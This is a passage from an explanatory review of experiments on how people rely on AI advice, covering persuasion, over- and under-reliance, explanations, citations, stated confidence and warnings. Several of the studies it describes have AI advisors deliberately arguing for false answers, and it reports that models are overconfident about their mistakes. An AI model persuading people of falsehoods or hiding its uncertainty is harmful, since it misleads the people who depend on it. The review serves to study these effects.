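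People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so take its past answers as better evidence about the next one. Another explanation is that the human advisors argued badly even when they were right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended a true answer, compared with about 5% for the AI system. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. These advisors were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over a doctor or an engineer.

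Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and falls when people see mistakes, rather than building up from a low level. In the fourth experiment, the AI system won 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant. The 90% it won after a perfect record was not clearly higher. But most of those first conversations involved a true answer, which gave the AI system an advantage it didn't have at the end. In a fairer comparison, the rate rose from 74% to 90%, so a good record may have increased trust. Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and another way of making it gave a less certain result.

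These experiments are a severe test of the recipient because chatbots don't normally have instructions to defend a false answer. A chatbot that gives a false answer by mistake might argue for it less skilfully, or more convincingly. The students earned nothing for being right, so they may not have tried very hard. Five short conversations are also very different from years of using the same system. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 is no longer one of its leading models. Only the first three experiments included students who received no feedback or whose advisor was always wrong, and all of those students attended one American university.

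### Whether true answers are more persuasive

If good arguments are easier to find for true answers than for false ones, recipients might be able to protect themselves from false advice by judging the arguments. The first experiment showed no sign of this on its last question, where advisors persuaded 76% of students when arguing for the true answer and 82% when arguing for a false one.

True answers had a larger advantage in persuading people who had been confident of their original answers. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations from all four experiments in which the advisor's record didn't determine whether it was telling the truth. The AI advisors persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with them when the advisors were right and 71% when the advisors were wrong. The estimated advantage of a true answer was only about one percentage point for a person who was 50% confident, but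 about 17 points at 90% confidence. This was mainly because people who were confident and right were hard to talk out of their answers.

The model occasionally gave up defending its assigned answer, nearly always when that answer was false. When those conversations are excluded, the overall advantage of true answers is no longer statistically clear, but it still grows with confidence. A language model may also argue best for whatever answer it would have given without special instructions. That answer was usually true in these experiments, but it might be false on a question where the model's training had misled it.

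The human advisors' results provide some evidence that an answer's truth itself makes it easier to argue for. They succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one. They argued for true answers about as successfully on questions they had originally got wrong as on those they had got right. The AI advisors in the same experiment succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, so they argued better and seem to have depended less on the answer being true.

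This offers little protection to a patient who doesn't know what is causing a rash. Truth helped only people who already had a firm opinion, and even their confidence was a poor guide, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who described themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

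### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A recipient who can't check an answer can accept it, reject it, or admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit that they don't know when an AI system offers an answer.

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong. The researchers chose such questions on purpose, because if the model had usually been right, people could have had a good reason to stop saying "I don't know".

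The first two experiments only counted how often people declined to answer. Without AI, they declined 36% and 44% of the time, and with AI 6% and 3%. In the later experiments, some participants also had money at stake, gaining ten cents for each right answer, losing ten cents for each wrong one and getting nothing if they declined:

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
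|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right. The advice therefore replaced some answers that they would have got right without help, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In the fourth experiment the advice appeared automatically, and the results were much the same as when people had to ask for it.

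Only the second experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake. Money made people more careful. In the second experiment, they consulted the AI system on an average of 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.4 when it wasn't. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to make people decline if they had AI advice, but its effect was similar with and without the advice.

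In the third experiment, the average participant playing for money would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, while a participant who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower how certain people need to be before they answer. People may instead require the same certainty as before but wrongly think they have it. Under the payment rule, people should answer whenever they are more than 50% sure. Participants who had AI advice and money at stake in the second experiment reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. Their mistake was being so confident when they were right only 17% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge they can't yet tell whether the cause is trust in the AI system, a lower perceived cost of answering,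 or the fluency of the answer.

The experiments show that people will replace "I don't know" with answers that are almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test a reliable advisor, so the experiments don't show whether people would accept its answers as readily. They also don't show that relying on AI is a bad policy in general, because people ordinarily ask about many things besides the questions that a particular model gets wrong.

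Suppose someone who follows AI advice is right on 90% of ordinary questions but only 9.2% of questions like these, the average in the experiments with no money at stake. Suppose also that without AI the person is right on 27.5% of both kinds. Following the advice then gives more right answers overall unless more than about 77% of the questions are the kind the researchers chose. Following it could still be a bad policy if wrong answers did much more harm than declining to answer, as a guess about a drug dose might.

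If the advisor is reliable, a fall in "I don't know" answers could be an improvement. A traveller who trusts the 90% guide and says which road leads to the town is more useful to a companion than one who refuses to guess. To tell this from over-reliance, researchers would have to vary how often the AI system is right and see whether people say "I don't know" more often when it is less reliable.

### Preferring one advisor and following another

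People's stated preferences are often a poor guide to whose advice influences them. Verdickt (2024), in *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, asked 3,600 people in the United States to imagine getting advice about the stock market. They were generally less likely to say they would follow it if they knew AI had helped produce it. The advice was imaginary, so they lost nothing by turning it down.

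The difference can disappear when people have money at stake. Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 people in one experiment and 578 in another whether they preferred human or AI advice. The participants then played an investment game for 32 or 26 rounds with advice from one or the other. Musso (2024), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports that they used AI and human advice to a similar degree, even if they preferred human advice. But people with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred.

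The experimenters decided which kind of advice each participant received. Outside the laboratory, people choose whom to ask, so someone who dislikes AI advice may avoid it altogether. Aversion could therefore matter a lot even if it doesn't affect people who have already received the advice.

People can also prefer one advisor to another without being influenced more by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided how to donate money after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisors, but their donations didn't differ between the three conditions. How much to give depends partly on what a person cares about, so an advisor whom people trust about facts may have little influence on it.

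### Good advice that people ignore

Under-reliance is easier to see when the right choice is indisputable. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had about 3,700 people choose between investment funds with advice from a chatbot or a human. Correct advice from the chatbot raised the share who made the best choice by more than 20 percentage points, while its misleading advice lowered that share by almost 30. Human advice had less effect in both directions.

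Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. The share who chose the better fund was 64% without a chatbot promoting the worse one and 34% with it. If 64% of the people given correct advice would also have chosen correctly without it, fewer than 16% of them still chose the worse fund. Those people relied too little on the correct advice, but misleading advice caused far more mistakes. A careful person could have avoided both errors by comparing what the funds paid.

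Older research on human advice suggests that under-reliance is more widespread. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), which found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an advisor's, when averaging the two would be more accurate. The loss of accuracy is small if the advisor is no better than the recipient, and grows as the advisor gets better. For example, if both have a typical error of 4 kilometres in estimating a distance, and their errors are independent, moving a third of the way leaves a typical error of 3.0 kilometres, compared with 2.8 from averaging. If the advisor's typical error is only 2 kilometres, moving a third of the way leaves an error of 2.7 kilometres, compared with 1.8 from weighting the advice optimally.

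People can ignore an AI advisor even after seeing that it is always right. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some students a single message from an "LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, without an argument or a chance to discuss it. For some of these students, the first four messages were all correct, and feedback confirmed this each time. When the message contradicted their original answer, they switched only 32% of the time on the first question and 28% on the fourth. Students who could discuss the question with an always-right advisor switched 74% of the time on the first question and 90% on the fourth.

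The students who saw only the message had fairly good reason to follow it by the fourth question. Someone who started out considering every level of reliability equally likely, and saw three right answers, should think the next one has an 80% chance of being right. If the student's own confident answers are right 55% of the time, and the student and the message make mistakes independently, the message is 77% likely to be right when they disagree. The students probably didn't know how often their confident answers were wrong, though by then the feedback had shown most of them at least one that was.

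The feedback did teach students to ignore bad messages. When the messages were always wrong, the share of students who followed one that contradicted their own answer fell from 29% on the first question to 4% on the fourth. Feedback on good messages produced no such change over the same four questions. Seeing that advice is good may still improve people's opinion of it, as a study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) found for ethical advice from AI. But people who think better of a source may still keep their own answer when the source disagrees.

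## Experiments on explanations, citations, stated confidence and warnings

People who never find out whether an AI system was right can't learn from feedback how reliable it is. Developers often try to help by adding things like an explanation, a list of sources, a statement of confidence or a warning to the answer. Any of these might help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or might only change how often they follow the advice.

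| | Recipient follows the advice | Recipient rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Gets the right answer | Wastes good advice |
| Advice is wrong | Makes a mistake | May avoid a mistake |

If an aid helps people tell good advice from bad, they follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. If it only changes how much they rely on the system, they follow more of both or fewer of both.

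Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and people follow 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. They will be right 62% of the time. A warning that made them follow only half of each would lower this to 50%, even though they would follow fewer wrong answers. An aid that made them follow 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones would raise it to 76%.

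### Explanations

An explanation can let the recipient check the answer, for instance by redoing a calculation, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 cases and wrong in 13. The participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones.

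Some participants said that a fuller explanation made them more willing to rely on the answer. They became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, for example by claiming that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each had hosted them twice. In a second round, the researchers suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. Participants gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases.

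Kim and colleagues then registered an analysis plan and ran a larger experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time, but nobody told the participants this or gave them feedback. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. The last column of the table is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

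| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw only an answer agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because the researchers chose questions where the wrong answer seemed more plausible. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about five. Explanations clearly increased reliance, but the difference between those two increases could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

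Explanations also made people surer of themselves, raising their average confidence on a seven-point scale from 4.6 to 5.3 when Theta was right and from 4.9 to 5.5 when it was wrong. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, but only 28% of those that came with an explanation.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not. The contradictions involved only three questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

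Most people still accepted the answers that came with contradictions, even though anyone who noticed the two population figures could divide one by the other. A patient reading a fluent paragraph about antibodies may have no similar calculation to check it with.

### Sources that people don't open

Sources helped Kim and colleagues' participants tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers came without explanations, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. But participants opened a source only 26% of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one.

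When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those without sources. More careful people may have been more likely to open a source, so opening it may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but most participants who opened one still gave the wrong answer.

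Sources alone gave the best results in this experiment partly because Theta was wrong so often. If people had behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would have been right 74% of the time with both explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. Accepting right answers would have mattered more because there would have been fewer wrong ones to catch.

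A list of sources can also reassure people who never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated how much they trusted each reply. Some replies came with one or five citations, and some of those citations were random links from other people's questions. People trusted replies with relevant links most, replies with random links less, and replies without citations least. They trusted replies with five citations no more than replies with one.

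Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 replies, or about 10%, even though moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as checking. They had less trust in the replies they checked than in the others. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

Even the relevant citations were weak evidence that the chatbot had used good sources, because the researchers found them by searching the web after the chatbot had written its reply.

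Two smaller studies found similar behaviour with commercial systems. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on or moved the mouse over fewer than a quarter of each system's references, but mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot and found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy without making people feel they needed to check them. When participants did check a fact, they often went to the same sources that Copilot had used. Doing so can reveal that Copilot misread a source, but not that the source is wrong.

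People describe themselves as more careful than this. In Pyae's survey, 67% of frequent chatbot users agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. They may overstate how much they check, but they may also check elsewhere, or check only when the question matters to them. Participants in an experiment have little reason to care about questions such as whether most South Americans live in Brazil.

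Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), who surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt*, note that expensive mobile data, paywalls and a shortage of local sources also make answers harder to verify.

Information about sources may be more useful when people can compare answers. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. People chose the better answer more often when they could see where the information came from, how well the facts supported the answer, or how much of the topic it covered. Their choices also depended on how clear and practical the answers were. Judging whether a single answer is correct is harder than choosing the better of two, since the better one may still be wrong.

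### When the source says it is unsure

A recipient can use a statement of confidence without understanding the subject. But the statement helps only if the source is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

The guide in the earlier example is right at 78 of 80 forks on main roads and 12 of 20 on forest tracks. Reaching the town is worth 100 to the traveller, and a night at the inn is worth 70. A traveller who always follows this guide averages 90. If the guide admits to being unsure on forest tracks, the traveller can stay at the inn then and average 92. If the guide expresses the same doubt at 20 forks chosen at random, a traveller who stays at the inn each time averages 86.

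In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people watched recordings of a puzzle task in which an AI system places pieces by following a person's instructions. Participants judged whether the system had chosen the right piece, usually without seeing it. When they had only the system's original message, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from the right ones.

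The researchers gave other participants a precise description of the piece and added an expression of doubt to the wrong placements. Those participants accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But the researchers had used the correct answers to decide where to put the doubts, and a developer who knew which answers were wrong could correct them instead.

In another condition, the researchers put the doubts where the model's estimates were least certain. Participants took notice of them but made no better decisions. The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. It was higher for a randomly chosen wrong placement than for a randomly chosen right one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

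### Whether current models know when to be unsure

Models also volunteer no doubts about most of their mistakes. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five openly available models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing something essential. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise answered as if nothing were missing.

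Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no expression of doubt such as "I think" or "might". Answers that did contain one were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. A reader who ignored every hedged answer would have avoided about a quarter of the wrong answers and lost about a ninth of the right ones. The models were not clearly more likely to hedge their wrong answers to incomplete questions than their wrong answers to complete ones. These were not the strongest models available, and the researchers set those that can reason at length to reason as little as possible.

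Asking a leading model for a confidence figure doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the audit of six labs' models described earlier, OpenAI's model was far too confident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports that Anthropic's model did better but was still mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a task about authorship. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident on average than others, so a high figure mostly showed which model had answered. This was one unusual task, and the same models may judge themselves better on others.

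ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that larger models and those that used more reasoning effort were generally better calibrated, but some newer models were worse calibrated than older ones.

A model's internal activity may indicate whether its answer is right better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses this activity to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, then adjusts the stated confidence to match. The method improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Developers could use such methods, but chatbot users cannot.

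*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise confidence figure too much, and that a model's calibration may not carry over to specialised subjects. For example, a model whose stated confidence is accurate on general knowledge could be badly overconfident about a rare disease.

### Warnings and enforced pauses

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms:

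- ordinary advice
- the same advice with a reminder to verify it
- the same advice with coloured highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an argument or calculation that left participants to work out the recommended answer

The table gives the results for logic questions on which the participant and the model initially disagreed.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
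|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three interventions made people follow wrong advice less often, but highlighting and leaving out the answer also seem to have made them follow correct advice less often. Only the reminder clearly improved the balance between following correct advice and following wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues made several such comparisons, so this result could be due to chance. None of the interventions measurably changed how many logic questions people answered correctly in the end.

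The reminder was identical for right and wrong answers, so it contained no information about which were wrong. If it helped, it must have helped by making people examine the argument. They could do this because a logic question contains everything needed to solve it. A patient who receives the same reminder with a diagnosis has much less to examine. Bo and colleagues also point out that people may stop noticing a warning they see every time.

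In the jar task, leaving out the final figure had almost the same effect on good and bad advice. The share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share for unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. People also spent much longer on the advice, but they did not get clearly better at telling which advice to use.

This is some reason to doubt that a forced pause would help much, since time to think is useful only if people know something relevant. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people wait for AI advice affected their behaviour, but they did not test a pause themselves.

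The June 2026 review by Blanchard and colleagues covers AI advisors that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. Few studies have observed people using such advisors in real settings, so the review relies mostly on experiments with similar tasks. It finds that general warnings are among the easiest aids to provide and have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one reviewed study, warnings made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims.

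More specific warnings look more promising. In an experiment covering three subject areas, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people notice its errors and rely on it more appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues caution that there is still little such evidence. No study they reviewed tested whether people are more careful with high-risk content, such as medical claims, than with lower-risk content.

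### A fact-checking tool that misjudged an unverifiable claim

Recipients might also use a second AI system to check the first, but the second system may not identify what it can't check. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (August 2026), Thinh, Du and colleagues gave 22 people an article about films and the data behind it. The researchers had planted six claims in the article, of which three were true, two were misleading, and one could be neither proved nor disproved from the data. Participants could use an automatic checker built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, question a chatbot, or examine the data themselves in tables and charts.

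The automatic checker always called the unverifiable claim either verified or misleading, whereas participants correctly labelled it unverifiable in three of their five verdicts. Five verdicts on one claim are far too few to estimate how often such tools make this mistake, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model. But the mistake is serious for people who depend on the tool, because they would believe that an open question had been settled.

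The checker matched the researchers' labels in 44 of 45 verdicts on true claims but only 12 of 29 on misleading ones. Participants did slightly better on the misleading claims, matching 15 of 29. Many of them tested the checker's verdict by drawing a chart of the data. One participant found charts too demanding and had to rely on the AI tools instead. Most participants were experienced with data and AI, so other readers might have found the checker's mistakes harder to spot.

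### Professionals who use AI advice

Professionals can check more than laypeople can, but warnings and stated confidence don't always help them. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists could see when an AI system was uncertain, but its uncertain predictions still made their assessments worse. A radiologist who knows a prediction is uncertain still has to decide how much weight to give it.

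Good advice can also fail to reach the person who needs it. In another study in the review, members of the public used leading AI models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their usual sources.

Some lawyers have filed documents containing nonexistent cases cited by an AI system, although they could have looked the cases up. Courts in several countries have penalised them for failing to check. A Canadian tribunal also held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. These rulings give professionals and companies a reason to check answers before a client or customer relies on them.

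### When the recipient has no means of checking

Explanations and sources are useful mainly to people who can evaluate them. A patient who can't judge an explanation or understand the linked medical paper is likely to get only reassurance from them. They could still protect the patient if a pharmacist or another doctor looked at them. A general warning or a pause may make the patient less willing to follow the advice, but it doesn't indicate whether this particular advice is wrong.

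Stated confidence and descriptions of where a system fails are better suited to people who can't check. The patient only has to notice that the system is unsure or that it often makes mistakes about rashes, and doesn't have to understand the diagnosis. But the best result so far for expressions of doubt comes from an experiment in which the researchers already knew the answers. Somebody also has to measure the system's confidence and failures on similar questions, because the patient can't tell whether a figure of 90% is accurate. A certificate, where one is available, avoids this difficulty because a program or another person can check the answer itself.

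Even an accurate statement of doubt is useful only if the recipient has an alternative to following the advice. A patient who learns that a chatbot is only 60% sure can see a doctor. A traveller who can't stop for the night and has no other way to choose a road should still follow a guide who is right 60% of the time.
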